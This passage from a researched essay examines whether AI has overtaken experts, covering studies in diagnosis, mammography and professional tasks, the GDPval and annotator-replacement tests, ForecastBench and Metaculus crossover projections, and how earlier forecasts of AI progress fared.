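| 21 physicians (56 cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
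| GPT-4o (304 cases) | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 (304 cases) | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Microsoft's system with o3, on a budget (304 cases) | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Microsoft's system with o3, several panels combined (304 cases) | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians answered only the 56 most recent cases, but the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set, so the choice of cases doesn't explain the gap. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorized those. o3 graded a system built on o3, so its grades could have been biased, but physicians at Microsoft checked 112 of them and disagreed with only five, four of which they thought were too strict.

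The conditions the physicians worked under are a bigger problem. They were not allowed to use search engines, language models or other online sources, because they could have found the cases there. All were generalists, mostly family doctors, and many of the cases would normally go to a specialist. They were asked to complete as many cases as they could, and spent an average of 12 minutes on each. Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and ask whether it would be better to compare such a system with a whole hospital team. Even so, the best of the 21 physicians got only 41% right, so reference books would have to help a great deal to close the gap.

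Every patient in the test also had a serious illness, unusual enough for the case to be published. A system that suspects a rare disease in everyone would do well on these cases but badly with a family doctor's usual patients. Nori and colleagues say they could not measure how often their system would find disease in healthy people.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced physicians on the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. At three stages, o1 and the physicians each listed possible diagnoses using only what was in the record at that point. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows how many lists included the exact diagnosis or something very close.

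| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Examination by an emergency physician | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at the third. At admission, o1 was ahead of the first physician by only two patients, while the two physicians were seven patients apart, so a third physician could easily have come out ahead of o1. Two physicians are a very small sample of the profession, and having them assess more patients would not fix that.

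The graders gave the same score only 54% of the time, but the blinding worked well. When asked whether a list came from a person or an AI, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%, so a preference for either side is unlikely to have affected the grades much. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that the AI "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". That is fair for the text data, but neither side saw or heard the patients. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency doctors often have to decide at once where a patient should go and what to do, which can matter more than the exact diagnosis.

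The same paper includes a test that addresses one weakness of Microsoft's study. On five cases about how to treat a patient, an early version of o1 had a median score of 89%. Physicians who had used their ordinary reference sources in an earlier study had a median of 34%. Lack of resources can't explain that gap, but five cases are very few, and the marking scheme came from a panel of 25 experts rather than from patient outcomes. The claim in the paper's summary that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments is too strong, because on another set of cases the model was not statistically better than physicians at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

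Whether any of these results is a crossover depends on what the AI had to beat.

| Study | What the AI had to beat | Crossover? |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Two radiologists, with at least one radiologist on the AI's side too | Yes for AI-supported reading, on cancers found. Not tested for AI alone |
| Dembrower and colleagues | Two radiologists reading independently | No. The AI matched them but did not beat them |
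| Nori and colleagues | One generalist without references, on rare published cases | Yes. Not tested against specialists or teams |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Two experienced physicians reading emergency records | Yes at the first two stages, for these two physicians. Not established at admission |

Newer models have since replaced both language models in these studies, so a "no" or "not established" may be out of date. A "yes" still applies only to the physicians and the kind of cases studied, however good newer models are.

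### Experts as graders

Most professional work can't be checked against a definitive result, the way a diagnosis can be checked against a biopsy. Two consultants can write different reports for the same client, and both can be good. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *GDPval* by asking other professionals which piece of work they prefer.

GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as law, nursing and engineering. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. A task takes a professional seven hours on average.

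OpenAI used 220 of the tasks for the main results. Experts in the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model did every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of nearly 2,000 comparisons per model.

When OpenAI published the benchmark in autumn 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. That figure is now out of date, because the scores of OpenAI's own models had been rising roughly in a straight line and several generations of models have appeared since then.

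The win-or-tie rate counts every tie in the model's favour, so if there are any ties, a model at 50% still loses more often than it wins. The model's 47.6% means the professional won outright in the other 52.4% of comparisons. If 10% of the comparisons were ties (an invented figure), the model won only 37.6%. Parity requires as many wins as losses, so with 10% ties the win-or-tie rate would have to reach 55%.

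A model that wins as often as it loses has reached parity only with the work it was compared with, which one professional produced for one task. Suppose the model's work is always as good as the median accountant's. It will beat a randomly chosen accountant half the time. But if a firm has three accountants do the task and sends out the best version, the model will win only when all three are below the median, which happens one time in eight. Many firms also improve on one person's work by having a senior colleague review and correct the draft.

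A win also doesn't show that the work was right. If both valuations of a company are badly wrong, one of them still wins. A loss counts the same whether the report would have cost the client millions or just had an ugly chart. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that their tasks state exactly what is needed, while in a real job it often takes effort to work that out, and that the models did worse when given less context. They add that no one could ask questions or revise the work after comments.

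The 220 tasks include only five from each occupation. That is enough to support a rough claim about office work as a whole, but too few to show that AI has overtaken lawyers or nurses.

### What disagreement hides

Two human graders agreed 71% of the time on GDPval. To see what this does to the results, suppose that one piece of work in each pair really is better, that there are no ties, and that each grader independently picks the better one with probability c. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

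c² + (1 − c)² = 0.71, which gives c ≈ 0.82

If the AI's work is really better on a share w of the tasks, its measured win rate is

0.82w + 0.18(1 − w) = 0.18 + 0.64w

| Share of tasks on which the AI is really better | Measured win rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 30% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 63% |
| 100% | 82% |

Random disagreement therefore pulls every result towards 50%, which makes whichever side is far behind, the AI or the professionals, look closer than it is. Under these assumptions, a model that was better at every task would still lose 18% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues count the lack of an upper limit among the benchmark's advantages, since they could replace the human work with that of stronger models. As long as the comparison is with human work, though, disagreement between graders keeps the highest possible win rate well below 100%. The real pattern must be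 messier, because some pairs are easier to judge than others, and because graders may want different things from a report, in which case neither version is really better.

Averaging over more graders would not remove preferences they share. On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 came first and did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, such as correct calculations. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 a general instruction to check its work carefully, including how its files looked when opened, its win rate rose by five percentage points. A client may well want a presentable document, but someone who claims that AI has better judgement than professionals needs to know how much of its win rate comes from appearance.

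The grading was not fully blind either. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Experts who recognised an AI's work could mark it lower or higher depending on their opinion of AI.

### Can an AI replace one of the experts?

Instead of asking experts to grade an AI's work, researchers can have both label the same items and see whether the AI fits in with the group. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a formal test. They designed it for researchers who want to use a language model in place of paid people to label texts or images. With three doctors classifying 100 scans, it would work like this:

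1. The AI classifies the same 100 scans.
2. The researchers leave out one doctor, say Dr Adams. For each scan, they count how many of the other two agree with the AI and how many agree with Adams. Whoever has more agreement gets the point, and if it is equal both get one.
3. They work out the share of scans on which the AI got a point, and the same for Adams.
4. The AI beats Adams if its share is significantly higher than Adams's share *minus an allowance*, called ε. The allowance reflects the fact that the AI is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for casual online workers.
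5. They repeat this for each of the other doctors, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the doctors.

The result can depend on the size of the allowance, ε. Suppose the AI gets a point on 85 scans and Adams on 90. Adams agreed with the others more often, and the difference in shares is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.05. That is three standard errors below the allowance of 0.2, so the AI "beats" Adams, which it would not do without an allowance. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. An AI that passes with the suggested values is a reasonable substitute for an expert at a much lower price, but it has not necessarily reached parity, let alone a crossover.

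Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six language models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some way of prompting it. The details varied a lot within a single task. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled to judge whether a lesion was symmetrical or had an irregular border. (The people they were compared with were undergraduates, not dermatologists.)

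The test works poorly when the experts share an error. Suppose all three doctors learned the same outdated rule, which makes them misread the same 20 of the 100 scans, and they read the other 80 correctly. One AI reads all 100 correctly, and another has learned the doctors' rule.

| | Scans read correctly | AI's share of points | Each doctor's share | Result, with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that is always right | 100 | 80% | 100% | Fails against all three |
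| AI that copies the doctors' error | 80 | 100% | 100% | Beats all three |

On the 20 difficult scans, the first AI agrees with none of the doctors, while each doctor agrees with the other two. The difference of 0.2 is as large as the allowance, so the AI can't be significantly above the limit. Calderon and colleagues prove more generally that, when the labels are categories, the ideal AI under this test always gives the majority's answer, whatever the truth is. If an AI became better than the experts, the test would penalise it wherever it was right and most of them were wrong.

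In Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, a regression model predicted survival, while the doctors' overall ratings barely did. Grading the model by how closely it matched those ratings would have penalised it for the differences that made it more accurate.

A later version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), is easier to run because it doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws a panel of human answers for each item, replaces one with the AI's answer, and checks that agreement within the panel doesn't fall by more than a set margin. Language models passed in about half of the cases tested. But the new test also measures how well the AI preserves what the human labels have in common, including any shared mistakes.

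Experts who compare finished work, as on GDPval, are less restricted, because people can often recognise an answer better than the one they would have given. An accountant who has forgotten a tax rule may see that the AI is right once its report cites the rule. But if the whole profession misunderstands the rule, the graders will probably mark the AI down for applying it correctly.

The best remedy is to find some cases, even a few, where the truth is known independently. Calderon and colleagues describe how to adapt their test to such cases by comparing the AI and each expert with the true answers instead of with the other experts, and setting the allowance to zero. The AI that read all 100 scans correctly would then beat all three doctors. This version also shows how many of the experts the AI beats, which an average can hide. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, an AI scores 70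 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The AI beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

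## Projecting the date of the crossover

The tests described so far show how AI and experts compared at the time of testing. To predict when AI will overtake the experts, forecasters usually extend a trend in the scores. They fit a straight line to the best AI scores,

S(t) = a + bt

where a is the line's value at the start and b is the change per year. Then they treat the human score, H, as fixed and work out when the line will reach it:

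t* = (H − a)/b

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best AI on ForecastBench had a Brier score 0.020 worse than the superforecasters' and estimated that AI was improving by 0.016 a year. At that rate, AI would close the gap in 15 months.

The projected date also depends on the starting point. GPT-4.5, which had the best AI score, came out in February 2025, and a line through its score at that date would reach the superforecasters' score in May 2026. Starting from the announcement date instead gives January 2027. The institute's projection, November 2026, differs from both because a fitted line doesn't have to pass through the latest score.

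The institute also fitted separate lines to the two types of question, which gave parity dates of June 2026 for dataset questions and March 2026 for market questions. Both dates are earlier than the overall one, even though the overall score is the average of the scores on the two types, because no single model had both of the leading scores. OpenAI's o3 led on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 led on market questions. A system that followed both lines would have reached overall parity by June.

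### How far a small error moves the date

If the true human score is 0.01 better or worse than the estimate, the date moves by

0.01/0.016 = 0.625 years, or about seven and a half months

This error doesn't shrink as the crossover approaches. Even when the line is a month from reaching the human score, the projected date can be off by seven months.

An error of 0.01 is quite possible. Karger and colleagues gave the superforecasters' original score as 0.096, with a 95% interval from 0.076 to 0.116. An error of 0.02 in either direction would move the date by 15 months. Adjusting for question difficulty removes some of this noise, but much remains. Dominus calculated an interval for the superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions that extends about 0.017 either way. Market questions count for half of the overall score, so they could add an error of up to 0.0085, which would move the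 date by about six months.

The wait also depends on how fast AI improves. With a gap of 0.020, the wait is 20 months if AI improves by 0.012 a year and 12 months if it improves by 0.020.

### What the published interval leaves out

The institute gave a 95% interval of December 2025 to January 2028 for its overall projection. Kučinskas and colleagues later explained that such intervals reflect uncertainty in the linear fit, not uncertainty about whether progress will stay linear. The interval for market questions began in March 2025, seven months before the institute published it, although the superforecasters were still ahead. A sensible forecast of the crossover itself would therefore need a wider range of future dates.

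A straight-line projection does not allow for a bend in the trend, and Metaculus's contests between bots and professionals show how badly it can fail. A line through the first four results, from summer 2024 to spring 2025, moves away from parity by about 3.5 points a quarter. It implies that the scores were equal at the end of 2023, before the contests began. Metaculus then reported a jump from −20.03 to −1.25 in spring 2026. Including that result reverses the slope and puts the crossover in spring 2027.

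The choice of models also matters, because the lines are usually fitted to the few that set a record. In mid-2025, the blog post *Forecasting AI Forecasting* fitted lines to three such models. The line reached the superforecasters' score in December 2028 when the models' scores included provisional marks for unresolved questions, and in May 2034 when they didn't. The post warned that both dates would be wildly off. A fit to record-setters is also slow to show a slowdown, because a year without a new record adds no point and leaves the projected date unchanged.

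The same post gave a much earlier date by using computing power instead of time. The ForecastBench paper had estimated that a model would match superforecasters when trained with about 6.5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, had used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶, and the largest training runs were growing nearly fivefold each year. At that rate, a model would have reached the required amount by about May 2025. Five months later, the superforecasters were still clearly ahead. The estimate of the required number of operations was extremely uncertain, with the top of its 95% interval nearly 900 times the bottom.

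The human score may also change. If people improve by h a year, the AI closes the gap at a rate of only b − h, and the wait becomes

gap/(b − h)

If people's Brier score also improves by 0.004 a year (h = 0.004), the 15 months become 20. If people improve as fast as the AI, the AI never catches up. They may well improve by using AI themselves. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy by 24% to 28%. Superforecasters would probably gain less because they already make fewer mistakes. But if a better assistant lowered their Brier score by a quarter, from 0.081 to about 0.061, this alone would delay the crossover by 15 months.

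Scaffolds have the opposite effect. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, the top five scaffolded bots beat a plain bot built on GPT-5 by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so a scaffold was worth 6 to 12 months of progress, with a midpoint of about nine. Metaculus's *FutureEval* (2026) adds that this holds only when the scaffold is built on the right model. Nine months may overstate the benefit of an ordinary scaffold, because the top five bots ranked so high partly by luck.

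Scaffolds also affect ForecastBench scores. The October 2025 projection came from models with basic prompts and no access to news, and the institute opened the benchmark to outside entries at the same time. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported in January 2026 that systems from xAI and Cassi had taken second place. Cassi's system compared its forecast with the market price and reconsidered if they differed a lot. This step alone improved its score by nearly 0.01, as much as the trend line would give in seven months.

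### How a change of scale moved the date

In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues used the same forecasts but moved the projected date from March 2027 to May 2027 because they had switched from the Brier score to the Brier Index.

The institute's October figures come from extending a line through just two models, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which came out 23 months apart.

| | Brier score (lower is better) | Brier Index (higher is better) |
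|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 0.131 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 0.101 | 68.2 |
| Superforecasters | 0.081 | 71.5 |
| Gain between the two models | 0.030 | 4.4 |
| Gap left to close | 0.020 | 3.3 |
| Months needed at the same rate | 15.3 | 17.3 |

On the Brier scale, the improvement AI still needs to reach the crossover is two-thirds of the improvement it has already made. On the Index, it is three-quarters, because the same improvement in Brier score is worth more Index points when the score is already good. A straight line on the Index therefore implies that Brier gains shrink over time, which puts the crossover two months later than a straight line on the Brier scale does. The published date also moved by two months.

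Kučinskas and colleagues say there is no strong evidence that progress is closer to a straight line on one scale than on the other. The two-month difference is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it would be larger if the AI had further to go.

### The projections so far

The table lists the projections in order of publication. "Panel" is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey panel, whose answers Good Judgment reported. "Pros" are Metaculus's Pro Forecasters. Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, and the economist Tyler Cowen gave their estimates on a podcast shortly before October 2025, so the years listed for them are approximate.

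| Published | Forecaster | Event | Projected date | Interval (95% unless stated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | *Forecasting AI Forecasting*, from trend lines | AI matches superforecasters on ForecastBench | December 2028 or May 2034 | – |
| Mid-2025 | The same blogger's own estimate | Best bots reach superforecaster level | Mid-2026 | October 2025 – 2030 (80%) |
| By October 2025 | Nate Silver | AI matches top human forecasters | 10–15 years (2035–2040) | – |
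| By October 2025 | Tyler Cowen | AI matches top human forecasters | 1–2 years (2026–2027) | – |
| October 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute | Parity on ForecastBench, all questions | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 |
| October 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute | Parity on dataset questions | June 2026 | November 2025 – April 2027 |
| October 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute | Parity on market questions | March 2026 | March 2025 – December 2028 |
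| January 2026 | Bastani and colleagues | Parity on ForecastBench, all questions | November 2026 | January 2026 – November 2027 |
| January 2026 | Bastani and colleagues | Parity on dataset questions; market questions | June 2026; August 2026 | – |
| February 2026 | Metaculus | AI models pass the Metaculus community; Pros | April 2026; mid-2027 | – |
| February 2026 | Panel medians: superforecasters; experts; public | AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 2028; 2030; 2033 | – |
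| March 2026 | Kučinskas and colleagues, Brier score | Parity on ForecastBench, all questions | March 2027 | February 2026 – January 2028 |
| March 2026 | Kučinskas and colleagues, Brier Index | Parity on ForecastBench, all questions | May 2027 | April 2026 – May 2028 |
| July 2026 | Astral Codex Ten | Scaffolded AI matches Pros | About January 2027 | – |

Metaculus's mid-2027 date is for plain models, the best of which trailed the professionals by about 16 points in May 2026. Subtracting nine months to account for the advantage of scaffolds would bring the date forward to autumn 2026. Astral Codex Ten made the same nine-month adjustment using scores read off Metaculus's graph, and found a remaining gap of five points, or about six months of progress. Several people in the field had told the blog that nine months was too low, but in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* it put plain models only about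 six months behind the specialised systems.

### How the projections fared

Dominus dates the first crossing on ForecastBench's published index to 29 June 2026, when Cassi's system moved above the superforecasters, though only on the index for market questions.

The published scores show that AI has crossed over on market questions, so the projections for those questions can be checked against them. October's projection was three months too early, and January's was about two months too late. The projection for dataset questions was even closer. The Forecasting Research Institute says AI caught up on those in May 2026, a month before the projected date. These are good results for straight-line projections with intervals a year or more wide.

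The market projection was partly lucky, however. GPT-4.5 led on those questions because it copied the market prices given in its instructions, and a system that only copies prices can't improve enough to pass the superforecasters. On the August index, even a perfect copy of the up-to-date price would have scored 72.3, more than three points below the superforecasters. The projection was right only because Cassi's system did something better than copying prices.

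The June crossing does not settle the forecasts about ForecastBench as a whole. In early July the superforecasters still ranked first overall, with an index of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. Lightning Rod sells forecasting models, and its own ranked fourth with 67.7. Later that month, the institute announced that parity was likely because the remaining gaps could be due to chance.

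That standard is easier to meet than the one in the projections, which give the date when the line reaches the human score. If the gap between the best AI and the superforecasters had a standard error of 0.01, it would no longer be significant in a one-sided test once it fell to about 0.016. At the rate of progress in the October projection, this would happen a year before the scores were equal.

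If the July announcement counts as parity, it came four months before the November 2026 date projected in October and January, and ten months before the institute's latest projection of May 2027, so the newest projection was the least accurate. The gap was 0.017 in both January and March, but the projected date had moved from November 2026 to March 2027 even before the change of scale, so the fitted line must have shifted.

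The panel's forecasts are also unresolved, because they require an AI to beat the superforecasters' score, not just come close. An early win wouldn't prove the panel wrong, since a forecaster whose median is 2028 gives a 50% chance of an earlier win. But the public's median of 2033 already looks much too late, because the best systems were within two points of the superforecasters' score by July 2026. The superforecasters gave the earliest date of the three groups, and even they expected AI to take longer than the trend line suggested.

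The crossing does not bear directly on Metaculus's projections, which involve different people and questions. Metaculus projected that AI models would pass its community by April 2026, but in May *AI Forecasting in 2026* still described them as only nearing the community's accuracy. On Astral Codex Ten's rough scale, the best plain model was at 20 and the crowd at 25, which would make the projection about half a year too early. Metaculus also projected that models would pass the professionals by mid-2027. The professionals won both of the 2026 rounds, but by margins that could easily be luck, and they faced a team of scaffolded bots rather than the plain models in the projection.

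Neither Silver nor Cowen specified how to test his estimate. On short-term questions like those in the tournaments, Cowen was much closer, and Silver's 10 to 15 years seems very unlikely to be right. Silver could still be right about forecasts many years ahead or the work of an established team, which none of these tests covers.

A forecast about the Metaculus Cup had a clearer result. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that in July 2026 Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning that summer's Cup at 15%, and that a bot won on 5 September. Their Brier score on the question was 0.72, but a single miss is weak evidence about their judgement.

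### Is there a ceiling near the human level?

Extending a trend line assumes that accuracy can keep improving, but part of any forecaster's error comes from chance in the events themselves. Even a forecaster who knows that a coin is fair can't expect an average Brier score below 0.25 on its tosses. Nobody knows the equivalent limit for questions about politics or business.

The table shows how such a limit would change the October 2025 projection. It assumes that AI starts at 0.101, initially improves by 0.016 a year, and slows as it nears the limit, with its rate of improvement proportional to the remaining distance.

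| Best Brier score that AI can ever reach | Months until it matches the superforecasters' 0.081 |
|---|---|
| No limit (straight line) | 15 |
| 0.040 | 18 |
| 0.070 | 24 |
| 0.080 | 48 |
| 0.081 or worse | Never |

A limit close to the human score can delay the crossover by years or prevent it, but a distant one hardly matters. If the limit were exactly 0.081, AI would get ever closer to the superforecasters without passing them. Some system would eventually top the leaderboard by luck, but the date would mean very little. AI would still reach parity within a set margin, after about 21 months if the margin were 0.005.

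Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists quoted by Astral Codex Ten, think human forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The case for this limit also draws on a 2010 study, coauthored by Daniel Reeves, that compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. The markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than the models' for sports and 6% smaller for box-office takings. These small gains suggest that there may be little room for better predictions.

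Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues that these gains are larger than they look. In sports, a model given the two teams' records beat one given only which team was at home by 0.8 percentage points, and the market added another 0.4, half as much as the records had. Leagues also use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, which makes games hard to predict. The sports markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 on the Brier score, while Metaculus's professionals beat it by 0.13 on their mostly geopolitical questions.

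Reeves and his coauthors anticipated part of this reply. They looked separately at games between strong and weak teams and found that the markets' advantage was still small. This weakens the argument about evenly matched teams, but it doesn't show that geopolitics has the same limit. A simple model captures most of what matters in a football game, and no similar model exists for most wars or elections.

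There is also evidence that individual people and markets have not reached the limit. Panels often beat all of their members, which would be impossible if the members' forecasts were as good as they could be. Averaging the AIA Forecaster's probabilities with market prices also gave better forecasts than the prices alone. Neither result shows how much forecasts could still improve. De Neufville thinks AI is not close to its ceiling because some of its faults, such as being unable to open certain web pages, should be easy to fix. That is plausible, but fixing such faults might only bring AI up to the human level.

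Astral Codex Ten's author puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%. He tried to estimate the ceiling on a scale where the professionals score about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100, using three comparisons:

- If AI improves on the best humans by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it will reach 56.
- If it improves on Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally good forecasters, by as much as that team improved on ordinary superforecasters, it will reach 65.
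- If top forecasters are as far from perfect play as top chess players seem to be, it will reach 85.

These are more illustrations than evidence. Each assumes that AI will gain as much as some earlier advance did, so none could have shown AI levelling off at human level. The author also calls the conversions napkin maths, and the figure for Samotsvety relies on the group's own generous account of its record.

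Even the higher scores would bring modest gains on a single question. If a market gives an event a 50% chance and the event is going to happen, he calculates that an AI scoring 56 would estimate 54% on average, and one scoring 85 would estimate 62%. An AI could therefore be clearly better than every human and still be unsure about most of what people want to know.

Whether the ceiling is 56 or 85 makes little difference to the crossover date, because AI would pass the professionals well before reaching either. Only a ceiling in the mid-30s would affect it much, and Metaculus's contests should reveal one fairly soon. If bots keep gaining 0.9 points a month and the professionals don't improve, the bots will lead by about 10 points in summer 2027. That is more than three times the standard error of the summer 2026 round, so a single round would probably show whether they have such a lead.

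The 2026 rounds don't yet show whether the trend is continuing or the bots are reaching a ceiling. The bots gained one point between spring and summer, compared with about four expected from the trend, but the standard error of that change was nearly four points. A score that stayed near zero through 2027 would be better evidence of a ceiling, unless the professionals had kept pace by using the same AI models as the bots.

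## How earlier forecasts of AI capability turned out

A projected crossover date is more useful if we know how far off such dates usually are. Enough public forecasts of AI progress have come due since 2021 to give a rough idea. A common reading is that forecasters underestimate how fast AI will improve on benchmarks and overestimate how soon it will replace people. The evidence for the first claim is good for 2021 and 2022 but weaker since then. The evidence for the second is thin, partly because only the forecasts that predicted the earliest replacement have had time to fail.

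### Benchmarks and contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes on each. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. The best score on MATH, a set of maths competition problems, was 6.9% in 2021. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and AI reached about 68%. AI also did slightly better than expected at understanding videos, but worse at recognising images altered to fool it.

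Hypermind's software limited how uncertain a forecast could be, which may explain part of the error. But Steinhardt also commissioned a forecast from Samotsvety, whose members had no such limit, and they gave only about a one in four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

Forecasters predicted a top score of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark for 2022. On the day the forecasts resolved, Google released a result that raised the record from about 7% to above 50%. Had the question closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been too high instead of too low. The forecasters were still badly wrong about the timing, because they did not expect a score above 50% until 2025.

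The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in 2022. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the average probabilities that participants gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY is a reading test, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students.

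| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their low forecasts for AI. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

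The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made a similar error in late 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the result may not show five years of progress in a few weeks. The median expert had in effect expected the best model to solve two of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. The question was about the best score by any model, so one lucky result could raise it.

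The forecasters also disagreed a lot, which the median doesn't show. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

AI Impacts' surveys include milestones that are narrower than "every task" but harder to score than a benchmark. In its 2016 survey of 352 researchers, the median forecast for when a machine could write a good high-school essay was 2026. ChatGPT could arguably do this when OpenAI released it in November 2022, which would make the forecast more than three years too late. A stricter standard for a good essay would put the milestone at a later date.

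Forecasters seem to have learned from the early misses. After the first MATH result, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither was a surprise. On Metaculus, the median forecast for *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%, higher than the actual 69.6%. But the paid Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

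By 2025 the errors had become smaller and went in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, most of them junior AI professionals who expected very capable AI soon. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, where they expected a top score of 88% and the best model reached 80.9%. All the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems.

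### Replacement and general ability

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In 2021 Swedish screening still used two radiologists per mammogram, so following his advice would have left hospitals short of radiologists. It is less clear whether he was wrong about accuracy, because the mammography studies have conflicting results.

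Some predictions with shorter deadlines have also failed. *2025 in AI predictions* collects and judges public claims about that year. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human, which the page rates "mostly false" while noting that AI's uneven abilities make this hard to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own project would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2025, and it did not. Aidan McLau had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a famous unsolved maths problem that year. None did, but at 60% confidence his forecast was only a small miss.

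*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is more useful because it contains many figures that people can check. It describes AI taking over software work in 2027 and rapidly becoming superintelligent. In February 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the measurable quantities were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In August, the project raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% to adjust its forecasts.

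The 65% figure depends on the project's choice to average over categories such as revenue and benchmarks. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, which the project considered less important. Errors in the original forecast also affect these percentages. Progress on one measure of coding ability was at 66% of the pace shown in a graph the project had published, but at 104% of the pace implied by the project's model, because the graph contained an error.

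The rise from 65% to 75% also does not show that AI sped up, because the project dropped old predictions in August, including its mid-2025 benchmark forecasts. One of those forecasts was among its worst misses. The project had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85%, but it reached only 74.5%. Dropping such a miss raises the average even if nothing else changes.

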